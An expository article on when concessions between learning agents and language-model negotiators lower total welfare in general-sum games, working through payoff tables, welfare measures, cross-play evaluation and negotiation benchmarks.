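# When concessions between learning agents lower total welfare in general-sum games

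## What a concession is and how it changes the total

In a game, each participant's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a general-sum game, the payoffs do not add up to a constant, so the participants' choices can raise or lower the total. Trade, road traffic, fisheries and most negotiations have this form. A participant makes a concession when it accepts less for itself so that someone else gets more. Concessions often raise the total, and much of the research on cooperation is about how to encourage them. But they can also lower it, either because the giver loses more than the receiver gains or because the receiver then changes its behaviour in a way that leaves the group worse off. Researchers have studied these effects in small mathematical games, in software agents that learn by trial and error, and in agents built on large language models, the AI systems that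 produce text.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a numerical payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The symbol u₁ stands for player 1's payoff. A payoff may measure money, points, or the reward signal that trains software. A strategy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. It can be as simple as "always play A", it can involve chance, and when the game lasts many rounds it can depend on what has happened so far.

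In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (A) or defects (B). *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0.5, 0.5 (total 1.0) | 0, 0.8 (total 0.8) |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.8, 0 (total 0.8) | 0.2, 0.2 (total 0.4) |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, taking the others' strategies as fixed. If player 2 plays A, player 1 gets 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B. If player 2 plays B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.2 from B. B is the best response in both cases, and because the table is symmetric, the same holds for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only one here is (B,B), and its total of 0.4 is the lowest in the table.

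An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome makes one player better off and none worse off. (B,B) is not Pareto-efficient, because both players prefer (A,A). The other outcomes are, including (A,B), where player 1 gets nothing, because any move away from (A,B) leaves player 2 worse off. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weaker requirement than the highest total, which only (A,A) reaches. Reaching equilibrium doesn't guarantee a high total either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation has a total of 6 and the equilibrium has a total of 2, so a designer who aims for equilibrium in that game is in effect aiming for the lower total.

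When players randomise, their expected payoffs are averages over the cells. If player 1 plays A half the time and player 2 independently plays A a quarter of the time, player 1 expects 0.2375 and player 2 expects 0.4375, so the more cooperative player expects less.

A concession cannot change the total in a constant-sum game, because the other players gain exactly what one player gives up. One example is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and only one can win. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) notes that measures of social welfare are of little use in that game, and changes the rules so that players also earn points for keeping fewer military units than their territory supports. The altered game is general-sum, since one nation can now do better without another doing worse. At the opposite extreme are games in which all players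 receive the same payoff. Nobody can make a concession in these games, because a player cannot lose while its partner gains.

Many of the games of interest are repeated, so the same players face the same payoff table each round and can react to earlier moves. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to one now. Suppose both players follow the rule "play A until the other plays B, then play B forever", known as grim trigger. Cooperating in every round is worth 0.5/(1−γ) to each player. Defecting now brings 0.8 once and 0.2 in every later round, which is worth 0.8 + 0.2γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more, so for players this patient, both using grim trigger is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 1.0 per round.

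It is one of very many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, a classical result that Garrido-Merchán restates for machine-learning researchers, patient enough players can sustain practically any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the minimum the other could force on it. In the table above that minimum is 0.2 for each player, so the total in an equilibrium of the repeated game can lie almost anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0.

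Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how the players arrive at their strategies. A learning agent starts without knowing the best strategy and adjusts its behaviour according to the payoffs it receives. The simplest kind, the naive learner, improves its own payoff step by step while treating the other agents as fixed, which is wrong if they are learning too.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained independent learners in Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard in which apples grow back faster the more of them remain in a patch. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, but picking slows regrowth for everyone. Groups of two to four agents kept the orchard productive in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, the incentive to over-pick became too strong. The agents quickly stripped the patches,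 nothing could regrow, and all of them ended up worse off. In that orchard, leaving an apple on the tree would have been a worthwhile concession.

### The partner's gain and the conceder's loss

A concession is a change of strategy that raises the partner's payoff and lowers the player's own, relative to a stated baseline. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2011), in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*, observe that a concession should benefit the other side, but that negotiators do not always manage this. In their example, a police officers' organisation and New York City had opposed preferences on almost every issue, but both wanted to fire the police commissioner. A party that "gave way" by agreeing to keep the commissioner would have hurt both sides. Such a move always lowers the total, but it is a blunder rather than a concession because it does not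 raise the partner's payoff.

For a genuine concession between two players, the effect on the total W follows from simple arithmetic. Since W = u₁ + u₂, the change when player 1 concedes is

ΔW = (partner's gain) − (conceder's loss).

The total rises if the partner gains more than the conceder loses, and falls if the partner gains less. In a larger group, the total also includes the effects on everyone else. Willis and colleagues also used an environment with five agents and several kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a blue one gives a reward of 3, divided equally among the other four. An agent that eats a blue mushroom instead of a red one gives up 1, each of the others gains 0.75, and the total rises by 2.

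In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the baseline is mutual defection (B,B) and player 1 alone switches to A, player 1's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0 and player 2's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Player 1 loses 0.2 and player 2 gains 0.6, so the concession doubles the total from 0.4 to 0.8. If player 2 were already playing A, player 1 would lose 0.3 by the same switch and player 2 would gain 0.5. A switch to A always raises the total in this table when the other player's action stays fixed.

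That depends on these particular numbers. A table is a Prisoner's Dilemma if its payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. Suppose the lone cooperator gets −0.6 instead of 0. The order and the equilibrium stay the same, but moving from (B,B) to (A,B) now lowers player 1's payoff by 0.8 and still raises player 2's by only 0.6, so the total falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

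Much of the literature on cooperation assumes from the start that the immediate effect of a concession is to raise the total. In the simplified game of *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, a cooperator pays a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b, so every act of cooperation adds b − c to the total. Willis and colleagues likewise define a social dilemma as a game in which an agent raises the total by cooperating, whatever the others do. These assumptions are reasonable ways to isolate the conflict between private and common interest, but results that depend on them cannot support the general claim that concessions help.

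Whether a concession raises or lowers total welfare also depends on the baseline. The total at (A,B) is 0.8, which is clearly higher than under mutual defection but lower than the 1.0 under mutual cooperation (A,A). Compared with (A,A), player 2 gains 0.3 and player 1 loses 0.5.

| Baseline | Outcome | Conceder | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | (A,B) | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| (B,A) | (A,A) | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
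| (A,A) | (A,B) | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

In the last row, player 1 concedes by changing its strategy, even though it plays A both before and after. Suppose player 1 had been cooperating only as long as player 2 did the same, and this condition kept the pair at (A,A). If player 1 drops the condition and cooperates regardless, player 2 can move to B without risk, and player 1 keeps playing A.

Whether player 1's generosity at (A,B) raises total welfare therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If the pair would have been stuck in mutual defection, the generosity raises the total by 0.4 per round. If player 1 could have secured mutual cooperation by refusing to concede, it lowers the total by 0.2. Experiments on concessions differ in which of these comparisons they make, and this sometimes explains why their results appear to disagree.

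### Three measures of welfare

The sum of payoffs is one example of a social welfare function, a rule that scores each outcome for the group as a whole. Utilitarian welfare is the unweighted sum of all players' payoffs, which is what W and "the total" refer to. Egalitarian welfare, which some authors call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the payoff of the worst-off player. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

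Whether a concession improves welfare depends on how welfare is measured. Suppose two players have payoffs of 9 and 1, and the richer one makes a concession that brings both to 4. The conceder loses 5 and the partner gains 3, so utilitarian welfare, the sum of the payoffs, falls from 10 to 8. Egalitarian welfare, the lowest payoff, rises from 1 to 4. If both players would get zero without an agreement, Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, rises from 9 to 16.

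Whether a concession raises Nash welfare depends on the baseline from which each player's payoff is measured. If a concession changes the payoffs from 9 and 1 to 4 and 4, their product rises from 9 to 16 when both baselines are zero. But if the richer player could have secured 3 without any agreement, and we measure that player's gains from there, the product falls from (9−3)×1 = 6 to (4−3)×4 = 4, so Nash welfare falls along with the sum. The sum has a different weakness, since rescaling only one player's payoffs can change whether the concession raises or lowers it.

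A concession by a player who already has little can also raise the total while reducing the lowest payoff. When player 1 moves alone from (B,B) to (A,B) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total doubles, but the lowest payoff falls from 0.2 to 0 and the product of the two payoffs falls from 0.04 to 0.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios that a language model wrote as two-player games, such as two defence ministries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The best outcome was the same under all three measures in 90% of them. All the exceptions were games of Chicken, in which each player would like the other to give way and the worst outcome follows if neither does. In these games, the sum was often the same for mutual cooperation as for an outcome in which only one player conceded. For example, payoffs of (5,5) for mutual cooperation and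 (3,7) for a one-sided concession both add up to 10, but (5,5) has the higher minimum and product.

The 90% figure should not be applied to other settings, because Cobben and colleagues studied only symmetric games, in which both players face the same prospects. The measures are most likely to diverge when players are in unequal positions, and learning agents can create such positions themselves. In Clean Up, another simulated orchard, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning the river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares several training methods there. The method with the highest total harvested 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65, while another harvested 1,353 apples and had a Nash welfare of 270. The difference of 52 apples is small relative to the measurement uncertainty, which was about ±316 for the higher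 total, so the two groups were about equally productive but divided the harvest very differently.

The same experiments also show a risk in dropping the sum altogether. In Commons Harvest, the settings that scored best on Nash welfare made some of the learners equal by reducing their production to the level of ordinary selfish agents.

Someone might still accept the lower sum in the move from (9,1) to (4,4) for several reasons. One is that the payoffs may be amounts of money, and an extra unit of money probably matters more to the person who has 1 than to the person who has 9. If well-being grows with the square root of money, the two outcomes tie, since 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. If it grows with the logarithm, the equal division has the higher total well-being, and ranking outcomes by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking them by the product of the payoffs. This argument keeps the utilitarian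 principle and changes only what is being summed, so it doesn't apply if the payoffs already measure well-being.

Rawls's argument applies in that case. He considered which principle people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. He held that they would protect the worst-off position, which favours (4,4). The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return. A person with an even chance of being either player expects 5 from (9,1) and 4 from (4,4), so on Harsanyi's view they should choose (9,1).

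*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four whose members had very unequal chances of harvesting trees, and chose whether an AI assistant would follow a rule of helping the most disadvantaged or one of collecting as many trees as possible. In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among participants who did not yet know their own position as among those who did. The effect was not significant in the remaining study, where the descriptions of the two rules were replaced with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording plays some part.

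In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while appeals to fairness in the participants' own explanations accounted for 51.2%. This gives little support to an objection Harsanyi's defenders might raise, that the participants were simply afraid of a bad draw. People who prefer the equal outcome seem to know that it lowers the total and to think equality is worth the loss.

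### The partner's reaction

So far the partner has mostly stood still. In a repeated game, or among agents that learn, a concession alters the situation the partner faces, and the partner may respond. It helps to split the change in the total accordingly. Let player 1 change its strategy from s₁ to s₁′, and let player 2, in response, go from s₂ to s₂′. Then

ΔW = [W(s₁′, s₂) − W(s₁, s₂)] + [W(s₁′, s₂′) − W(s₁′, s₂)].

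The first bracketed term is the direct effect of the concession if the partner's behavior doesn't change. The second is the effect of the partner's reaction. The two effects can differ in size and sign.

In a game of Chicken from Garrido-Merchán, two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. At first player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, for a total of 9. Player 1 then concedes by swerving too. While player 2 still swerves, player 1's payoff falls by 1, player 2's rises by 4, and the total rises to 12. But player 2's best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which makes the payoffs 2 and 7 and returns the total to 9. The reaction of −3 cancels the direct effect of +3, so the concession ends up only transferring 5 units from player 1 to player 2. If player 1's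 payoff in that final outcome were 1 instead of 2, the total would end at 8, lower than where it began, even though the concession at first raised it.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a concession can change the total solely through the other player's reaction. If both players use grim trigger and player 1 switches to unconditional cooperation, play doesn't change at first, because both were already playing A. But the switch removes the threat that kept player 2 at A, and if player 2 finds this out and moves to B, the total drops from 1.0 to 0.8 per round. Shah and Marden prove a similar result for a learning rule that leads to (A,A), the outcome with the highest total, when both players follow it. If player 1 always plays A instead, the rule leads player 2 to B, and the pair settles at (A,B).

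The partner's reaction can also raise the total. If a player moves from (B,B) to A, the total rises by 0.4 directly, and by another 0.2 if the partner then moves to A too. Whether the partner does so depends on its strategy and on how it learns. An experiment that freezes the partner's behaviour measures only the direct effect.

Concessions can lower the total directly or through the way other agents react. A negotiator may give up something worth more to itself than to its partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of language-model negotiators, therefore scores an agent's movement toward the partner's wishes separately from its gains on its own priorities. Two players may yield at the same time and fail to coordinate, as when a couple who want to spend the evening together each go alone to the event the other prefers. A partner that learns from experience may discover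 that it can take more without penalty. When agents give some weight to the total as well as to their own payoffs, the equilibria may change, and the agents may end up in one with a lower total than selfish agents would have reached. A group may also sacrifice more than its goal requires. In the game studied in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players with 40 units each must contribute a combined 120 units to avert a catastrophe, and each unit beyond that lowers the total by one.

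## How evaluations compare an agent's payoff with the total

To see whether a concession lowered the total payoff, a reader needs the conceding agent's payoff and its partner's, with and without the concession. Evaluators of learning agents often publish only the agent's own payoff, or one score that combines both agents' payoffs. The results also depend heavily on which partners the evaluator chose.

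### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself. In cross-play, it plays against agents from other training runs or other methods. Evaluators usually put cross-play results in a table with a row and a column for each agent. The table below covers three strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each cell shows the row strategy's long-run payoff per round, with the pair's total in parentheses.

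| | Against always A | Against always B | Against grim trigger | Average own payoff | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (cooperate) | 0.5 (1.0) | 0 (0.8) | 0.5 (1.0) | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Always B (defect) | 0.8 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Grim trigger | 0.5 (1.0) | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.5 (1.0) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The self-play results lie on the diagonal, where unconditional cooperation and grim trigger both give each copy 0.5. The two strategies differ only against a defector, where the unconditional cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 0.8. Self-play can't reveal this difference because both copies follow the same rule and neither exploits the other's cooperation. Even in a game with unequal roles, the two copies get the same average payoff once each has played both roles.

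Unconditional cooperation has the lowest average payoff for itself and the highest average total, partly because its total includes the 0.8 that the defector took from it. The averages also depend on the mix of partners. Always B and grim trigger tie at 0.40 in this pool, but adding a second unconditional cooperator raises always B to 0.50 and grim trigger only to 0.425. With no unconditional cooperators in the pool, grim trigger earns 0.35 and always B earns 0.20. An agent can therefore have the highest average over all partners just because the pool contains partners that are easy to exploit.

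A cooperative language model can score much higher in self-play than with other partners. In GT-HarmBench, the benchmark of high-stakes scenarios, Cobben and colleagues score a pair of models by how often their joint choice reaches the highest available total. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 88% of scenarios with a copy of itself and in 67% with the other 14 models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, its score fell by 44 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast, which almost always defected in those scenarios, scored 35% overall with a copy of itself and 39% with the other models. Across the 15 models, the better a model did in self-play, the more its score fell with other partners (correlation −0.98).

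The benchmark counts a pair as successful only if it reaches the maximum, so one-sided cooperation (a total of 0.8 in the table above) and mutual defection (0.4) both count as failures. These drops therefore don't mean that cooperating with a defector lowered the total. Mixed pairs also did better in one type of game, Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different options. Success there rose by 6 points on average in cross-play, because two copies of the same model often both insisted on their own favourite.

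*PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models as negotiators, condenses its cross-play results into one skill estimate per model, measured relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers cannot calculate from these estimates how much each pair of models earned together.

Cobben and colleagues built their cross-play table by recombining choices that the models had made without knowing anything about their opponent. Such a table can measure only the direct effect of a concession, since no partner can react. In *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012) instead let five learning algorithms keep adapting to each other during play, and reported each algorithm's own payoff along with the sum and product of the players' payoffs. In games where the players disagreed about the best outcome, an algorithm that always plays a Nash equilibrium strategy earned the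 highest payoff for itself, 3.045 against 3.033 for an algorithm that learns how its partner's actions vary with its own. The second algorithm had the higher sum, 6.098 against 6.067. The differences are only about half a percent, but which of the two algorithms ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by own payoff or by sum.

### Seventeen bargaining methods in one table

In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) offer a way to build a cross-play table without giving every partner equal weight. They compared three fixed strategies with 14 methods of training neural-network agents in Deal-or-No-Deal, a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player knows only its own values for the goods, and the whole pool is worth exactly 10 to each. The players take turns proposing a division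 until one accepts, and both get zero if there is no deal.

Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Player 1 values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing, while player 2 values the book at 1, the hats at nothing and each ball at 3. If player 1 takes the book and the hats and player 2 takes the balls, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 9. If they swap shares, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1. The players therefore share an interest in finding a good division as well as in reaching a deal.

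Li and Wellman used two versions of the game. The undiscounted version lasts up to ten rounds, and delay does not reduce the payoffs. The discounted version lasts up to 30 rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the payoffs by 0.935, and after every round there is a 12.5% chance that the talks end without a deal.

Training is partly random, so one method can produce agents with quite different bargaining habits. Li and Wellman therefore ran each method with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. They estimated the payoffs for every pair of resulting strategies from 20,000 simulated games. They then treated the choice of method as a "meta-game" in which each of two players picks one of the 17 methods and receives that pairing's average payoff. To measure uncertainty, they rebuilt the meta-game a million times, each time drawing ten seeds per method at random with replacement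 and recomputing every score.

For each rebuilt meta-game they looked for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, a mix of methods against which no single method earns more than the mix itself does. If there were several, they aimed for the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Let σ* be that mix, let π be the method under test, and let u(a, b) be what a earns against b. The three scores are

regret = u(σ*, σ*) − u(π, σ*),

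uniform score = the average of u(π, m) over the other methods m,

product = u(π, σ*) × u(σ*, π).

Regret is how much more payoff an agent could have received against the equilibrium opponent by playing the best available reply, so zero is the best score. The uniform score weights every partner equally, however weak. The product uses both sides' payoffs, and Li and Wellman intended it to measure high social welfare and fairness together.

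Two of the fixed strategies, Soft and Tough, take opposite approaches to conceding. Soft accepts every offer and proposes a random division if it has to move first. Tough rejects every offer and proposes only divisions that maximize its own payoff. The table compares them with G-Search, one of the best learned agents, which looks ahead through possible continuations of the bargaining before each move.

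| Game | Agent | Regret | Uniform score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | G-Search | 0.01 | 6.22 | 44.3 |
| Undiscounted | Tough | 1.80 | 4.02 | 6.6 |
| Undiscounted | Soft | 3.19 | 3.77 | 27.0 |
| Discounted | G-Search | 0.01 | 6.08 | 43.2 |
| Discounted | Soft | 1.92 | 4.35 | 36.0 |
| Discounted | Tough | 4.54 | 2.69 | 2.3 |

In the undiscounted game, Tough earns more for itself than Soft does on both the regret and the uniform score. A partner that waits until the last round must accept Tough's small offer or get nothing, so refusing to concede often works. When delay shrinks payoffs and talks can break down, Tough does worse than Soft on every measure, and its regret is even worse than that of a strategy that moves at random. Both Tough and Soft do much worse than G-Search in both games.

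The uniform score can be misleading, as the small table above suggests. In the undiscounted game, the search-based agent G-Search-IDPPO ranked third of the 17 on the uniform score but only eighth on regret, because part of its average came from doing well against weak partners. One weakness of regret is that it depends on which equilibrium the evaluator selects. It also measures only the agent's own payoff, so an agent could have low regret while leaving its partner with little.

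### From the product to the sum

Li and Wellman report the product of the agents' average payoffs rather than the sum, and the two can rank outcomes differently. Because the score multiplies averages, it is also a poor measure of fairness within a single deal. If one side gets everything in half the games and the other side gets everything in the rest, both average 5 and the product is 25, even though every division was as unequal as possible.

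The product of two payoffs limits their sum. In the undiscounted game, the payoffs of Soft and the equilibrium opponent have a product of 27.0. Their sum is therefore at least 10.4, which it would be if the payoffs were equal, and at most 12.7, because no agent can earn more than 10. The payoffs of G-Search and the same opponent add up to at least 13.3, so that pair earned more in total than Soft and the opponent did.

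Based on the product of 6.6 alone, Tough's sum could be anywhere from 5.1 to 10.7, which slightly overlaps Soft's range, but the regret scores narrow it further. Soft and Tough faced the same opponent, so the difference in their regrets means that Tough earned 1.4 more than Soft. Soft must have earned at least 2.7, or its opponent would have needed more than 10 to reach the product of 27.0, so Tough earned at least 4.1. Tough's regret of 1.8 also means that it earned at most 8.2. If Tough earned between 4.1 and 8.2, its sum cannot exceed 9.0, which is below Soft's minimum of 10.4.

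In the discounted game, Soft's sum is between 12.0 and 13.6 and Tough's is at most 10.2, so Soft again beats Tough. It is less certain that G-Search beat Soft, because G-Search's sum could be as low as 13.1.

The individual payoffs can be estimated roughly if the equilibrium opponent consists mostly of the strongest agents, which Li and Wellman repeatedly found in the equilibrium mix. Two such agents whose payoffs have a product of about 44 would each earn about 6.65 against each other. Subtracting a strategy's regret from 6.65 gives its own payoff, and dividing the strategy's payoff product by that number gives the opponent's payoff.

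| Undiscounted game, estimated | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search | 6.6 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Soft | 3.5 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tough | 4.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

On these figures, an agent that switched from the stubborn Tough strategy to Soft, which always agrees, would lose 1.4 while its opponent gained more than 6, and the total would almost double. An agent that switched to Soft from G-Search, a competent bargainer, would lose about 3.2 while its opponent gained about 1.1, and the total would fall by about 2. Whether always agreeing raises or lowers the total therefore depends on the strategy it replaces.

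The experiment can't show what would happen if the opponent kept learning. Tough was the best response to Soft among the 17 methods, so a partner that trained against Soft would have an incentive to become tougher. The rankings are specific to small neural networks and the training methods of 2024, but an evaluator can apply the procedure to any set of agents and could report the sum of their payoffs alongside the scores with almost no extra work.

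### Payoffs on different scales

Adding two players' payoffs makes sense only if a unit of payoff means the same for both. Suppose one outcome gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 9 and 2, and another gives them 6 each. If player 1 concedes by accepting the second outcome instead of the first, the total rises from 11 to 12. If we multiply all of player 1's payoffs by ten, the outcomes become (90, 2) and (60, 6), and the same concession lowers the total from 92 to 66.

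Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 doesn't change how player 1 ranks outcomes or gambles over outcomes, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. A concession that lowered player 1's original payoff by l and raised player 2's by g increased the total whenever g was greater than l. After the rescaling, g has to be greater than 10l. An evaluator can't determine from the game's strategic structure which of these tests is right.

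The minimum has the same problem because it compares one player's payoff with the other's. The product doesn't have this problem if the evaluator measures each payoff from a fixed baseline and rescales the baseline with the payoff. With a baseline of zero, the products for the two outcomes rise from 18 and 36 to 180 and 360, so their order stays the same.

Evaluators usually deal with this by choosing a common scale. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the full pool is worth 10 to each player, so either player counts as equally well off if it gets everything it wants. This convention would hide the difference if one player needed the goods far more. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy went further and used rankings as payoffs in their two-player games, from 1 for a player's least preferred outcome to 4 for the most preferred. Their sums therefore treat the step from worst to second worst as equal to the step from second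 best to best, for both players.

Cobben and colleagues study symmetric games, so giving both players the same weight is a natural choice. They score each outcome by the sum, the minimum and the product of the players' payoffs. For the product, they first subtract from each player's payoff the lowest payoff that player could get in the game. A model's accuracy under each measure is the share of scenarios in which the model and a copy of itself jointly reach the highest possible score.

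GPT-5.1, the language model that wrote the scenarios, also chose the payoffs, on a scale from −10 to 10. In most of the games the exact numbers hardly matter. In a Stag Hunt, for instance, both players prefer mutual cooperation to every other outcome, so it has the highest sum on any scale. Chicken is different. Let R be each driver's payoff if both swerve, T the payoff for going straight while the other swerves, and S the payoff for swerving alone. If the driver who is going straight concedes by swerving too, that driver loses T − R and the other gains R − S. The total changes by

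(R − S) − (T − R) = 2R − (T + S).

This concession raised the total in 61% of the Chicken scenarios, left it unchanged in 33% and lowered it in 6%. In many of these scenarios, shifting a single payoff by one or two points would have changed the concession's effect on the total. The Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios were much less sensitive to such shifts, since 2R exceeded T + S by a clear margin in all 490 of them.

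The ties also affected the models' scores, because with a tie a one-sided concession is optimal on the utilitarian measure but not on the Rawlsian one. In Chicken, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 54% on the utilitarian measure and 40% on the Rawlsian one.

Cobben and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the exact payoffs by drawing 1,000 new sets for each scenario, keeping the players' order of preference and the models' choices fixed. In Chicken, the utilitarian optimum changed in 67% of the draws. The models' overall scores fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of Chicken, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The comparison between models is therefore fairly robust, unlike the absolute scores for Chicken. However, each draw transformed both players' payoffs in the same way, so the test does not cover players who use different units. The draws also kept 2R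 above T + S in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which guaranteed that the optimum there would not change.

### Competitions that rank agents twice

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run round-robin tournaments between negotiating programs since 2010. The programs negotiate under fixed deadlines and, as *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes, keep their preferences private. For the first few years, the organisers ranked programs only by the utility each obtained for itself. From 2014 they also measured social welfare, the sum of the utilities in the negotiations that a program took part in, and in several years they named separate winners for the two measures.

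The two rankings can agree, as in 2015, when a program called Atlas3 won both. More often different programs win, and a high place in one ranking says little about a program's place in the other. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a program that came second in own utility in 2022, only 0.001 behind the winner, in a contest that scored social welfare separately. The criteria have since changed again. According to *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), the 2025 negotiation league used own utility and "Nash distance", which is based on how close agreements are to the one with the highest product of gains. The supply-chain league ranked programs by profit alone, so neither league used the sum of the agents' payoffs.

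Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, built a program that can pursue either aim or a mixture. An early version won the social-welfare category in 2018. The later one, HerbT+, aims to maximise

β × (average utility of all parties) + (1 − β) × (own utility),

where the user sets β between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the program accepts a loss whenever the others together gain more than it gives up. At β = 0.5 it is far less generous than the number suggests. With three parties, a unit of its own utility then counts for two thirds and a unit of anyone else's for one sixth, so the others must gain four times what the program loses. It would turn down many concessions that raise the total.

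HerbT+ can't observe the other parties' preferences, so it estimates them from their behaviour. For each opponent, it fits a statistical model to the offers that opponent has made, accepted and rejected, and uses the model to predict how likely the opponent is to accept any given offer. It treats a high chance of acceptance as a sign of high utility for that opponent. It then scores every possible offer, picks the best, and accepts another party's offer if that scores at least as well after allowing for losses from delay.

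Stern and colleagues compared HerbT+ with 15 leading programs from the 2015 to 2018 competitions, in three-party negotiations against a pool of 63 programs. With β = 1, HerbT+ had the highest average welfare in six of the seven bargaining problems. In the seventh, the only one where delay did not reduce payoffs, HerbT+ scored 0.744 and the best program scored 0.763.

Much of HerbT+'s advantage came from speed. In the problem with the steepest discounting, it reached a welfare score of 0.354 and finished after 85 rounds on average, while Atlas3, in second place, scored 0.271 and took 108 rounds. Before discounting, Atlas3's agreements scored higher, at 0.589 compared with 0.586 for HerbT+. When Stern and colleagues reran the problem without discounting, HerbT+ dropped to fifth place. Its early agreements were good for the group because discounting reduced the value of later ones. Soft likewise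 did better in the discounted version of Deal-or-No-Deal.

A program that gives weight to the total payoff also needs to be tested against partners that do not. *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner whose weight on the average payoff changes during play. The weight grows while the learner earns more than the average and shrinks while it earns less. The learner is meant to reach the highest total in self-play, and to fall back on a Nash equilibrium against a selfish partner to avoid exploitation. A single welfare score averaged over all partners would not show whether it met each goal.

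### What a report of results must contain

An evaluation has to report each side's payoff separately. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined a benchmark in which six language-model agents negotiate over a construction project. Its main measure counts a deal as a success if at least five of the six parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum acceptable score, so a deal can pass even if the sixth party gets almost nothing. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added the sum, minimum and product of the parties' scores so that a high overall score could not hide five agents ganging up on one.

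*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports each player's payoff alongside the total, which takes little space. For human players in a game called the Bargaining Table, it lists 23.8 for player 1, 27.6 for player 2 and 51.5 for the pair. Readers can't recover the separate payoffs from the sum alone, which they need to calculate the minimum or the product, or to check what happens under a different scale.

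Identifying a concession from these three figures also requires a baseline. The evaluator has to run the more generous strategy and the less generous one against the same partner, in the same roles and on the same problems, and report both players' payoffs for each run. Subtracting one run's payoffs from the other's gives the conceder's loss and the partner's gain. If the partner changes between runs, a difference in the total may come from that change rather than from the concession.

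Evaluations should also report failed deals and delay, since these can outweigh everything else. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and counted a failed negotiation as zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, achieved a joint score of 0.54 out of a possible 1. GPT-5.4 ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's overall score, which gives credit for avoiding timeouts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the higher sum, product and minimum. The sum alone doesn't show whether a model lost value by agreeing to poor deals or by missing good ones. Conceding more might help with the missed deals but make the poor ones worse.

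Finally, the reader needs to know whether the partner could learn. An evaluator can measure the payoffs with the partner's strategy fixed, then let the partner train against the more generous agent and measure again. If the total rises in the first measurement and falls in the second, the partner's adaptation caused the loss, not the concession itself.

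## Giving up the wrong things in a negotiation

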